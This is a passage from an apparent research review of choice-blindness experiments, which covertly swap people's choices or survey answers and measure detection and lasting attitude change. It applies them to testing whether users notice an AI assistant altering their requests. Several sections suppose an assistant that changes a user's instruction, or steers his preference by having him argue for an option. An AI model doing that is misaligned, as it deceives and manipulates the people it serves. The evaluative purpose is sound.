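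The other evidence is weaker. Pension savers caught more of the replacements that changed the risk, but these always came second, and McLaughlin and Somerville concede that the difference is statistically significant largely because of their assumption about people who had already left the experiment. The results from adolescents are harder to reconcile with the view that similarity is decisive. Other students had rated the similarity of the two chairs at 4.1 out of 10 in one version and 8.1 in the other, a much wider gap than in the 2005 experiment. Yet detection did not differ measurably, even when the researchers used reports made afterwards, which were far more common than immediate objections.

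A difference between what people chose and what they are later shown probably helps them detect the switch only if it involves something they paid attention to while choosing. This would explain why other people's similarity ratings predict detection so inconsistently, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

### Familiarity and memory

Knowing the subject seems to help, although the evidence conflicts. In the pension study, each extra correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge was associated with a detection rate about 8 percentage points higher. Yet participants who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to detect a replacement. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest they may have been less interested in the task. The two measures overlap, and financial knowledge on its own had almost no correlation with detection (.09), so the 8-point figure depends on the statistical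 model.

In the same model, detection was 4 points higher for every additional minute spent choosing and 6 points lower for every additional fund in the portfolio. The second result makes sense, since one wrong line is easier to overlook among six than among three. But participants decided for themselves how long to take and how many funds to pick, so the differences in detection may reflect how careful they were rather than the time or the number of funds.

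The best evidence that familiarity helps people notice swaps comes from children choosing between chocolates. Children who liked chocolate more were better at catching swaps, but how strongly they preferred one of the chocolates on offer to another made no difference. This fits recognition better than desire, since a child who is familiar with chocolates can tell that he has the wrong one even if he would have been nearly as happy with it.

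Sagana and colleagues tested whether people miss swaps because they have forgotten their original answers. After participants had seen the altered ratings, the researchers told them that some had been changed and asked for the originals. Participants gave the exact original number for 46% of both the altered and the unaltered ratings, and gave the altered number as their own in 2.7% of cases. They gave the exact original for 43% of the alterations they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that was not statistically significant.

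So people can miss an alteration without having forgotten their answer. But the experiment does not rule out forgetting as a partial cause. Recalled ratings were about twice as far from the originals when the program had altered them (0.53 points against 0.27), and they had shifted toward the alteration. Participants may also have rated the face again instead of remembering their first rating, which would often give the same number.

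Eyewitness research supports the same conclusion. In an experiment described in *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), researchers misled witnesses about whom they had identified, and 39.8% still had not noticed when asked in a questionnaire afterwards. Witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely to report the change on the questionnaire, but according to Sagana and colleagues, those who objected immediately were no more accurate than those who missed it. Good memory may help people more after they are asked about a change than before. Marchant and colleagues cite another experiment in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first led participants back through their decision. This suggests that people often have the information they need to notice a change but do not use it.

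### Personal relevance and compliance

Sauerland and colleagues found little difference in detection between adolescents whose choices had consequences and those whose choices did not, though critics of the face experiments have long said that people would pay attention if the choice mattered to them. The researchers told some of the students that their headmaster would use their answers to choose new furniture for the school. These students caught 11.1% of the swaps, against 9.5% for students who were only comparing chairs. There were nine objections in all, far too few to rule out a real difference, but the rates of reporting afterwards were also similar (57.8% and 54.8%).

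The younger children's results were mixed. When the researchers used erasers, younger children detected more swaps after saying which they liked (56%) than after answering a factual question, such as which animal is faster (31%). Older children detected fewer swaps after stating a preference (50%) than after answering a factual question (65%). The two kinds of question differ in more than personal relevance, because a factual question has a right answer that the child can check again.

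Real consequences have not improved detection much either. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose. The promise did not change detection of jam swaps, and detection of tea swaps was lower with it (19.6%) than without it (46.3%). The researchers think shoppers without a gift may have claimed detections they hadn't made. Shoppers with a gift may also have been reluctant to complain. Letting children keep their chocolate made no difference to detection, although they caught most of the swaps either way.

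These stakes are small, and nobody has swapped a choice that would alter a participant's life. Researchers have used more serious material when altering people's stated opinions, including moral and political ones, and Sauerland and colleagues cite work in which people overlooked changes to their own answers about rules they had broken. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (*Human Factors*, 2026) addresses covertly changed options in applied military contexts, where overlooking a change could have far more serious consequences than in a choice between jams.

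The adolescents' need for approval, measured by questionnaire, did not correlate significantly with detection, either at once (.12) or afterwards (.14). If people noticed the swap but were too obliging to mention it, those who care most about approval should have objected least. Marchant and colleagues report that measures of this trait and of compliance have consistently failed to explain who misses swaps.

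Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, gave a computer version of the face task to 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults. They reasoned that autistic people are less susceptible to social demands, so the autistic group should have objected more if politeness produced the effect. With groups this small, only a very large difference could show up reliably, so the comparison cannot exclude a moderate influence of politeness.

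The evidence counts against the idea that choice blindness is a weakness of especially agreeable people, but social pressure may still matter. A questionnaire measures how obliging someone generally is, whereas a particular situation can keep almost anyone from speaking up. People report more swaps when the experimenter seems incompetent.

### Choosing what to vary

To measure how often users will catch an altered decision, an assessor should start with the kind of decision those users make and vary how much the alteration changes it. Changing "cancel" to "suspend" is a different test from moving a delivery date by a day. The same alteration should also appear in both a two-line confirmation and a page of details, to test the effect of output length. Participants should state their confidence before they see the result, and the sample should include people who know the subject and people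 who don't. Giving some participants a real stake in the outcome would also be useful, because the existing evidence on stakes comes from choices about jam, tea, chocolate and chairs.

The number of people a study needs grows quickly as conditions are added. Two or three well-chosen comparisons with a few hundred people each will be more useful than ten with 20 each.

These detection rates do not transfer to AI assistants. The 13% rate for faces cannot be used to estimate how often users would notice a change while their instruction is still on the screen. The high rate for chocolate does not mean that users will notice changes to whatever they care about, since a familiar taste or wrapper is much easier to recognize than a changed clause in a letter. The pension experiment most closely resembles an assistant's summary, because participants read a list of their own decisions with one item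 wrong. But the choices were hypothetical, the participants had handed in their original answers, and most of them were in their twenties.

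## Telling an unnoticed swap from an unreported one

Covert detection means noticing a swap at the time but not reporting it. Most of the detection rates in the previous section count only objections, so they cannot distinguish covert detection from a failure to notice.

To check for it, Moore and Haggard suggested swapping more important choices and giving participants independent evidence that they sometimes don't get what they chose. Johansson and colleagues replied by pointing to participants' surprise. They also argued that the dynamic between experimenter and participant is just the kind of social interaction in which people form most of their intentions. That is a fair point about everyday life, where people also defer to waiters and doctors. But if deference explains the participants' silence, the experiment is evidence about deference and much weaker evidence about self-knowledge.

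### Helping people remember before they look

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that participants could detect far more swaps with help remembering their choice. They repeated the card trick with 30 management and engineering students, planning three swaps for each. For two of the swaps, participants looked at the picture and explained their choice as usual. For the other, the experimenter left the picture face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes about how he had chosen. The experimenter asked him to see the two faces again in his mind and go back through the moment of choice step by step, but never asked "why," which tends to produce justifications. After the interview, the participant turned the picture over.

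| When the participant showed that he had noticed | Usual explanation (48 swaps) | Guided interview (25 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| Only afterwards | 11 (23%) | 12 (48%) |
| Never | 32 (67%) | 5 (20%) |

The interview came before the participant saw the wrong face, so the rise in total detection from 33% to 80% mostly shows that better recall helps people notice a swap. It doesn't show that people who accepted a swap without the interview had noticed it.

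The middle row is more relevant to covert detection. Even after spending so long remembering a face, 12 of the 20 people who detected the swap said nothing until the end of the experiment. Nine of those 12 then identified the right picture immediately, just before or just after the researchers revealed the trick. The sample is small, though, and the interviewer knew which pictures he had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that he gave no hints about the faces, but a long and attentive interview could also have made participants more comfortable speaking up.

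### Swaps that people noticed and let pass

Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two computer experiments in Tübingen, Germany, to find covert detection. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of color photographs for three seconds each and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On 16 of the trials, they then rated the picture and their confidence and looked at a cross for 2.5 seconds. Next they saw a single picture for five seconds before explaining their choice aloud. On eight of those 16 trials, this was the picture they had rejected. An eye tracker measured their pupils during the five seconds, because pupils widen when people are surprised.

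Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. They then revealed the swaps, asked those who had kept quiet why, and had participants mark on a sheet of all 30 pairs the ones they thought had involved a swap. The second experiment used nearly the same procedure with 23 people, who chose the more attractive of two women's faces shown in grayscale.

| | Photographs | Faces |
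|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 185 of 328 (56.4%) | 110 of 184 (59.8%) |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83.3%) | 20 of 68 (29.4%) |
| Reported swaps identified afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Other trials wrongly marked as swaps | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected, yet they identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had taken the wrong pictures for part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. Most people who objected to only some of the swaps said they had stayed silent about the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had malfunctioned. One participant spoke up at the sixth swap and said they had suspected the same thing earlier but had not been sure.

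Pooling the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. They call their evidence conclusive and suggest that choice blindness reflects reluctance to report swaps rather than failure to notice them.

The best evidence for covert detection is what people said before they were told about the swaps, because the debriefing cannot have given them the idea. Before the debriefing, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the wrong pictures, including at least three of the ten who had never objected. Covert detection is therefore real and was common in this experiment, but the evidence for how common it is in general is much weaker.

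### How much of the silence was covert

The 65.5% figure averages two very different results, and 115 of the 135 supposed covert detections come from the photographs. A larger face experiment would have lowered the pooled figure. The ten people who never objected also account for more than half of the unreported swaps in the photograph experiment, so the result depends heavily on how those ten understood the task.

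Participants may have understood the swap unusually because of how the task was set up. They were guessing how other people had rated the pictures, and half of them saw "right" or "wrong" after each of the first five choices. They could easily have taken the other photograph as a correction, or as a request to argue for the other side. It is harder to interpret a swap this way when an experimenter hands you a face and asks why you preferred it.

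Who counts as silent also depends on how detection is scored. One participant whom the researchers count as silent reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that," and then gave reasons for the picture anyway. Under the 2005 standard, any sign that something had gone wrong counted as detection, so those reactions would have been concurrent detections.

For the faces, the 29.4% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Participants later identified only about half of the swaps that they had openly reported, so the identification task must also have missed many that they had noticed silently. It could be too high because some correct marks were guesses. A rough correction handles both problems. Let *u* be the share of unreported swaps that people identify later, *r* the same share for reported swaps, and *g*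 the share of ordinary trials that they wrongly mark. If people remember silently noticed swaps as well as reported ones, and mark unnoticed swaps only by guessing, then:

covert share of unreported swaps = (*u* − *g*) / (*r* − *g*)

This gives a covert share of about 96% for the photographs and about 47% for the faces. The figure for the faces depends heavily on the guessing rate. The 8.7% is an average over all 22 trials without a swap, including 14 where nobody asked for an explanation. Participants who realized that swaps happened only when they had to explain a choice would have guessed only among the explained trials. If all the wrong marks fell on the eight no-swap trials with an explanation, the guessing rate there would be about 24%, and the covert share would drop to 19% for the faces but stay at about 96% for the photographs.

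People marked the swaps after learning about them, which creates another problem that the correction cannot remove. Suppose a participant missed a swap but remembers praising the picture of the lighthouse. He now sees the lighthouse next to a harbor, recalls that he liked the harbor better, and works out that this must have been one of the swaps. He would mark it correctly without having noticed the swap when it happened. A low rate of false marks doesn't rule this out, because he is reasoning from accurate memories. Memorable photographs make this inference easier, so it could have inflated the result where covert detection seems most common. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that later inference may have influenced the identifications.

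They also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A participant at a keyboard can blame his finger or the software, but one who pointed at a photograph and watched it slide toward him is more likely to conclude that he misremembered. In Tübingen, everyone who answered the question said, after being told of the swap, that they had noticed it, while the Lund group describes many participants as utterly surprised.

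Covert detection probably happens away from computers too. In the field study of eyewitnesses, 68.3% of the pedestrians did not object at once to the wrong face, according to Sauerland, and 39.8% still reported nothing on the questionnaire afterwards. So about two in five of those who were silent at first later said they had noticed, though some may have realized it only when asked.

### What a wider pupil means

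The researchers measured pupil size to test whether participants had noticed swaps they didn't report, without relying on their memory or honesty. In both experiments, pupils were wider on swap trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant objected. The researchers found no reliable difference in pupil size between reported and unreported swaps.

Swaps that people neither reported nor identified later are harder to interpret. Grassi and colleagues had predicted that pupils would respond to these swaps as they do to ordinary trials. The response was small and not statistically significant for the photographs, but that estimate comes from only 16 trials in 11 people, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The prediction failed for the faces, where pupils widened about as much as on reported swaps. Either participants had noticed these swaps and forgotten them by the end, or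 a pupil can widen at a wrong face without the person realizing that it is wrong.

Researchers connected with the Lund group have preferred the second explanation. *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) compared eye movements and pupil size on detected and undetected swaps and reported objective markers of detection. If silent participants had noticed the swap, one would expect their eyes to behave like those of people who object, so a difference between the two groups of trials suggests that silent participants missed it. In a 2023 paper, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues found that pupils widened on unreported swaps, but less than on reported ones. They took the smaller response as a possible sign of extra mental effort in people who remained unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues reply that the 2023 experiment had no identification task, so its unreported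 swaps were probably a mixture of ones participants missed and ones they noticed but didn't mention.

An average response is compatible with either of these readings. A medium-sized average could mean that every unreported swap produced a mild reaction, or that a third of them produced a full one and the rest produced none. Individual trials might separate the two cases, but pupil size is a noisy measure. In Tübingen, classifying trials by pupil size distinguished swap trials from ordinary ones only about two times in three, and reported swaps from unreported ones no better than chance.

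Brain scans give some support to the Lund reading. Vogel scanned 57 people during a face task and found that detected swaps were accompanied by activity in brain areas involved in monitoring outcomes and in reasoning, while undetected swaps produced no such activity. Grassi and colleagues cite this work as showing that swaps trigger error and surprise signals, but the finding applies only to detected swaps. If most of the participants who said nothing had noticed the swap, their scans should have looked more like those of the people who objected. A scanner can miss weak activity, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

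People may also notice the swap but let it stand because they dislike contradicting themselves or can't be bothered to correct it. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, altered three answers on a political survey for each of 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of the alterations. Neither a preference for consistency nor a liking for hard thinking predicted who would make corrections; only the extremity of the original answer did. They conclude that these motives do not explain the silence, although a sample of 118 is small for ruling out modest influences.

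### Trust in the experimenter

Marchant and colleagues came close to carrying out Moore and Haggard's suggestion of giving people a reason to expect mistakes. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed its design before the results were in. Participants chose between women's faces on a computer, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of 15 pairs. Whenever a face came back, they gave a reason by clicking one of several buttons, one of which read "I chose the other card."

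In the first experiment, 53 of the 77 students saw a fake Windows error after the eighth pair and went for help. A professional actor playing the experimenter then spent three minutes fixing it, either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skills. The other 24 saw no error. In the second experiment, with 41 students, the same actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or disparaged the laboratory before the task began.

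| Swaps reported | Expt. 1: competent | Expt. 1: no error | Expt. 1: incompetent | Expt. 2: competent | Expt. 2: incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th pair | 15% | 13% | 11% | 0% | 25% |
| 10th pair | 11% | 13% | 44% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 14th pair | 15% | 29% | 30% | 14% | 15% |

In the first experiment, the groups were alike before the error. Afterward, reports jumped only among people who had met the incompetent experimenter. People who saw the experimenter confidently fix the error reported no more swaps than people who saw no error, so seeing the computer fail was not enough to increase reports. The differences were no longer significant by the last swap. In the second experiment, the effect appeared at the first swap and then faded.

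These are small groups, and the 25% in the second experiment is five people. The third experiment, run online with 442 people, is the best check on these results. The only hint about the researchers' competence was a welcome message that presented them as experienced professors or as inexperienced students. Participants again reported more swaps at the start when they expected the researchers to be less competent, and again the difference disappeared by the second swap.

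In the researchers' model, a wrong face gives participants a noisy sense that something is off, which they report only if it passes a threshold. That threshold is higher for people who trust the experimenter. An incompetent experimenter could therefore raise detection either by making errors seem more likely or by making it less awkward to point one out. Marchant and colleagues lean toward the first explanation but cannot rule out the second.

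False alarms, in which people rejected a face they really had chosen, help a little in telling unnoticed swaps from unreported ones. In the second and third experiments, people who expected incompetence raised more false alarms (2.9% against 0.4%, and 3.9% against 2.4%), so they had become readier to complain in general. In the first experiment, false alarms hardly differed after the error, so people were probably not just clicking the button more freely. But they could have been checking more carefully or reporting mismatches more openly, since either would raise correct objections without raising false ones.

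Vogel removed almost all of the social obstacle to reporting a swap. In an online experiment, 200 people chose between faces and each experienced eight swaps. Half knew nothing about the swaps, and the other half knew they would occur and were asked to catch them. The uninformed group missed 58% of the swaps, and the informed group still missed 24%. People asked to report swaps have no obvious reason to hide the ones they see, so reluctance cannot explain that 24%.

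This limits how common covert detection could have been. If people who are looking for swaps notice at least as many as people who aren't, then at least 24 of the 58 percentage points of unreported swaps in the uninformed group were real failures to notice. At most about three fifths of the unreported swaps could have been noticed, and the true share is probably lower because people who expect swaps also look harder. That limit is compatible with the Tübingen result for faces but well below the one for photographs.

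Trust probably affects what people conclude as well as what they say. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) suggest that people accept a swap when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs of a mismatch. In the 200-person experiment, uninformed participants were less likely to catch their first swap the later it came, as one would expect if each correct trial made them trust the program more. A participant who has come to trust the program might briefly doubt the feedback, then decide that he must have misremembered. He hasn't quite missed the swap, but he isn't hiding anything either, so neither "unnoticed" nor "unreported" describes the case well.

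### Designing a test that separates the two

A test for covert detection can build on the stepwise interview from 2005, with some additions.

1. Offer an easy way to object on every trial, including the ordinary ones. "I actually prefer the other one" is a good label, because it lets people correct the outcome without accusing anybody. It also catches people who have changed their minds, which the later questions can sort out.
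2. Record what people say and do from the moment the outcome appears, so that a "Huh?" before the explanation counts.
3. After the open question about anything odd, but before mentioning swaps, show each pair again and ask which option the person chose and which one came back to him.
4. Reveal the swaps. Ask people to mark the ones they noticed at the time separately from the ones they recognize only now.
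5. Ask those who kept quiet why they did, and include "I didn't notice" and "I thought it was my mistake" among the answers.

The tester can then apply the correction above, taking the guessing rate only from ordinary trials that looked just like swap trials to the participant. Two comparison groups would make the result much more convincing. One group looks for swaps from the start, and its misses show how many swaps are hard to see even for people who have every reason to report them. The other group sees no swaps but answers the same final questions, including whether it noticed any. The share who say yes measures how often people claim to have noticed a swap that never happened.

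Pupil measurement is optional. It can show that a group of people reacted to swaps, but not whether a particular person noticed a particular swap.

### When silence is enough to do harm

Take the user who asked an assistant to cancel his gym membership and got a letter requesting a suspension. If he sends it, he remains a member whether he overlooked the change or saw it and assumed he had phrased his request badly. For harms that come from the action itself, the rate of objection is the right measure, and an assessor doesn't need to know what went on in the user's head. The same is true of a developer who treats the absence of complaints as a sign that users got what they asked for. (Annotators who notice a problem with a label and stay silent raise a related difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

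Whether users missed a swap or noticed it without objecting matters when somebody claims that an assistant changed what users want, or that it did so without their noticing. If an assistant suspends an account that a user asked to cancel, a user who noticed still knows that he meant to cancel and can say so later, while one who missed the change may come to believe that suspension was his own idea. Low objection rates alone are therefore poor evidence of covert steering.

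This distinction also affects the remedy. A visible button for correcting the record should recover many of users' real decisions if they notice changes but hesitate to object. If they don't notice, they won't use the button, and they need to be shown their original words next to the assistant's version. Users who notice the mismatch but blame themselves also need to see the original words, because otherwise they can't find out that the mistake wasn't theirs.

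## Measuring whether a swap changes later preferences and attitudes

A person who accepts a swap may still want what he wanted before, or he may come to prefer what the swap gave him, and researchers can't tell which from detection rates alone. If the gym member sends the letter asking for a suspension but still means to leave, he can cancel when he notices that his membership has resumed. If accepting the letter has made him prefer a suspension, he has no reason to correct anything, and he may ask for another suspension next year without any swap. A developer would then see nothing wrong in his later instructions and ratings, because they would reflect the altered preference.

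### Telling a changed preference from noise

To find out whether a swap has a lasting effect, a researcher asks for the same choice or rating again, once soon after the swap and once after a delay. Mixing the old questions with new ones makes it harder for participants to see what the researcher is comparing. Some answers will change anyway, because people rarely mark a scale in the same place twice, so the researcher also needs to know how much the same participants' unaltered answers change. A separate group that experiences no swaps is useful too, because discussing opinions with an experimenter might itself change them.

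The comparison can still go wrong, as it did for decades in research on choice. Psychologists asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose, and the psychologists concluded that choosing it had made people like it more. As Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) recount in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Chen and Risen then had people give both ratings before they chose. The rating of the item they later chose still rose, although the choice came too late to have caused it. Any single rating is imprecise, and the item a person chooses is more likely to be one they rated too low the first time.

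A swap avoids this problem because the experimenter randomly decides which option to return to the participant. But this works only if the researcher compares all the swapped trials with all the unswapped ones. Suppose a participant accidentally marks the wrong end of a scale, and the experimenter's alteration happens to correct the error. He will accept the altered answer, and a week later he will give the opinion he held all along. A researcher who looks only at accepted alterations would count this as a lasting change of attitude.

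### Later choices between faces

Johansson and colleagues performed the card trick on 40 people, with three swaps in 15 pairs of faces, and then showed them every pair again without swaps. Participants repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when they had explained a face they really chose, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. The second figure includes the swaps they detected, so the comparison is fair. For undetected swaps alone it was 43.8%, so participants picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. At the end they rated the faces one at a time on a ten-point scale. The chosen faces scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected ones in unswapped pairs but only 0.2 higher in swapped pairs, mainly because the rejected faces in swapped pairs received higher ratings.

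Familiarity might explain some of the effect, since participants also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. To test this, the researchers openly handed 20 other people the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice for 78.3% of such pairs, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they chose. Among another 20 people who experienced ordinary swaps, the figures were 61.6% after a swap and 83.3% otherwise. Johansson and colleagues conclude that mere exposure cannot be the mechanism. Exposure is probably not the whole explanation, but it may account for part of the effect, because the two drops, of 10 and 22 percentage points, are not reliably different with groups this small.

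All of this happened within one session. In the Singapore experiment, the effect on ratings had faded after about two weeks. However, Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* that participants had learned of the swaps before they judged the faces again.

### Opinions minutes after an alteration

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements, which were either general principles or current controversies. When a participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, a lightly glued slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to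 monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter then asked the participant to read the statement aloud and explain the answer.

Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, including those they reported only afterwards. Raters who did not know the original answers then judged which side each explanation supported. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The researchers revealed the trick immediately, so they could not test whether any of those views would have lasted.

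Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) studied voting intentions in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They approached people in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, because voters' stated intentions are generally very reliable by then. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from one coalition to the other, and then answered 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers favoring the other side, then secretly stuck it over the first.

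The 113 people whose answers were altered corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 mm toward the altered side. Among 47 people who had discussed and added up their real answers, it moved 1.7 mm.

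Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Another 19% went from a preference to undecided, 6% went from undecided to a preference, and 10% switched sides. Those who switched moved 71 mm on average, so this 10% accounted for nearly half of the average shift.

A study in Argentina did not replicate this result. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used trained magicians to repeat the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential runoff. Participants detected 40% of the alterations they discussed, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their vote. If one in ten had been willing to switch, as in Sweden, a sample this size would very probably have included at least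 one person who switched. Some participants said they felt too strongly about the other party, and others said the questions had missed what mattered to them.

An online version completed by 3,106 people also found no reliable effect. Voting intentions changed for 5% of people with altered answers and 3.9% of people without. This is weaker evidence against the Swedish result, because the program moved answers only just past the midpoint and did not ask for reasons. It then told everyone that an algorithm had matched them with the other candidate, regardless of their answers.

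A few weeks before the 2016 US election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). They then moved 69 people's answers toward the middle of the scale and left 53 others' answers unchanged. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. One man had put "experienced" at 94% on Clinton's side of the scale, and his answer was changed to 59%. He explained that Trump was "a really successful businessman" and that Clinton had spent years in office, so both were experienced.

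Nearly all participants (94%) went on to justify an overall score that described them as open-minded. But arguing for this moderate position did not make their views of the candidates measurably more moderate. When they rated each candidate's competence as a leader, the gap between the two was 53 points, compared with 48 in the control group. In an online experiment with 498 people, Clinton and Trump supporters accepted the alterations at nearly identical rates.

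McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to religion. In *I once was blind*, they report from three studies that it can be used to manipulate religious beliefs and attitudes directly.

### Political attitudes a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) kept the alterations secret for a week. They tested 140 people at Lund and then repeated the experiment with 232. Participants rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Half the participants only read out the statement and said what their answer meant, while the other half also explained their reasons. Participants in both groups could press a button to change an answer. They rated the same statements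 again on paper, mixed with new ones, a few minutes later and about a week later.

A hypothetical participant shows how this works, using the ratings with which the researchers illustrate their scoring:

1. **Original answer.** The statement proposes that the state take over schools from local municipalities. He marks 25, so he disagrees.
2. **Altered answer.** The tablet shows his mark at, say, 75, so he appears to agree.
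3. **Explanation.** Asked why he agrees, he says that children should get an equally good education wherever they live.
4. **Minutes later.** He marks 60.
5. **A week later.** He marks 30.

He moves 35 points toward the altered answer within minutes, but only 5 points of that shift remain after a week, and he disagrees with the proposal again. Five points from one person could be noise. The average shift across many people can show a real change if it is larger than the shift in answers that nobody altered.

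Participants corrected about half of the alterations in both experiments. The table shows how often their later answers fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones. The row for all alterations averages the two rows above it, weighted by how many alterations participants accepted and corrected.

| | Expt. 1: minutes later | Expt. 1: a week later | Expt. 2: minutes later | Expt. 2: a week later |
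|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted alterations | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Corrected alterations | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All alterations | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Unaltered answers | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The figures for accepted alterations exaggerate the effect, because people accepted more alterations of opinions they held weakly, and some of those opinions would have crossed the midpoint anyway. The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Altering an answer raised the chance that it would be on the other side of the midpoint a week later by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. If the alterations had no effect on people who corrected them, the whole increase came from the half who accepted. In that case, about 27% and 21% of accepted alterations would have caused a lasting change of side, instead of 41% and 47%.

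This is still a considerable effect for a single brief exchange, after which participants spent a week with their usual friends and news. Across all altered answers, the average shift remaining after a week was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, smaller than the talk of changing sides might suggest.

Lasting effects also appear outside politics. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Merckelbach and others in which people rated their own psychological symptoms, such as trouble concentrating. The researchers secretly raised some of the ratings, and over 60% of participants did not notice. A week later, those participants rated the altered symptoms higher than the unaltered ones.

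### False belief or argument

An accepted swap could change a preference in two ways. A person who believes he gave the swapped answer may infer that he holds that opinion, or he may persuade himself by coming up with arguments for it. Most swap experiments include both, because the experimenter presents a false answer and then asks for reasons.

Evidence for the first explanation comes from memory. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, had 37 people choose between faces on a computer, with eight swaps in 36 pairs. About 15 minutes after the task, participants saw a face from each pair and said whether it was the one they had chosen. They were right 78% of the time for unswapped pairs and 73% for swaps they had detected, but only 44% for undetected swaps. They recognized the faces themselves about equally well in all three cases,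 so they had mostly forgotten which one they chose, not what they saw. (The people whose numerical ratings Sagana and colleagues altered, by contrast, rarely adopted the false numbers as their own.)

The political experiments suggest that arguing for an altered answer also matters. Combining both experiments, Strandberg and colleagues estimate that accepted alterations shifted later answers about 10 points further when participants had explained the altered answers than when they had only read them aloud. But across all altered answers, accepted or not, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, which was not statistically significant.

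Part of the reason may be that participants who had to explain themselves corrected more alterations, by about 10 percentage points in each experiment. Those extra corrections probably came from people with firmer opinions, so a larger share of the alterations accepted in the explaining group would come from people who were easy to sway. But including corrected alterations in the analysis dilutes any real effect of arguing for an accepted one. The experiments therefore make it plausible that explaining strengthens the change, but don't establish by how much.

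Among participants who accepted an alteration, speaking time made no measurable difference to how much their attitudes changed, although one might expect people who argue for longer to change more if arguing causes the change. Among those who corrected an alteration, people who took longer ended up slightly closer to the false answer. The researchers had noticed informally that these participants often began defending the altered position before backtracking.

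The most direct test compares people who are deceived about a swap with people who know about it. Olson, Artenie and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, a preregistered study of 145 students. The students answered questions about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they may be useful, and then explained three answers. One group explained their real answers, and another explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance. In the second group, 80% did not notice the change. A third group knowingly explained hypothetical answers altered in the same way.

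A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers reported less avoidance on those three items, and the researchers found no large difference between the groups. People can therefore change their own answers by arguing for ones they know are not theirs. In much older research on role playing, people who argued aloud for an assigned position also moved toward it.

False belief may still add to the effect despite this result. If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 50 students, so the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Students who knew that their answers were hypothetical could also see which way the researchers had moved them, and some may have answered accordingly a week later. Olson and colleagues propose that both believing the answer is one's own and explaining it play a role.

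An assistant could therefore shift a user's preference even if it records his decision accurately. For example, it could correctly note "cancel" but then ask him to list the best reasons for suspending. To separate the effect of a false record from the effect of arguing for an option, a tester could compare four groups: users who only see a false record, users who see one and explain the recorded choice, users who knowingly argue for the same option, and users who do neither.

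### How strongly people hold the opinion, and how far the change spreads

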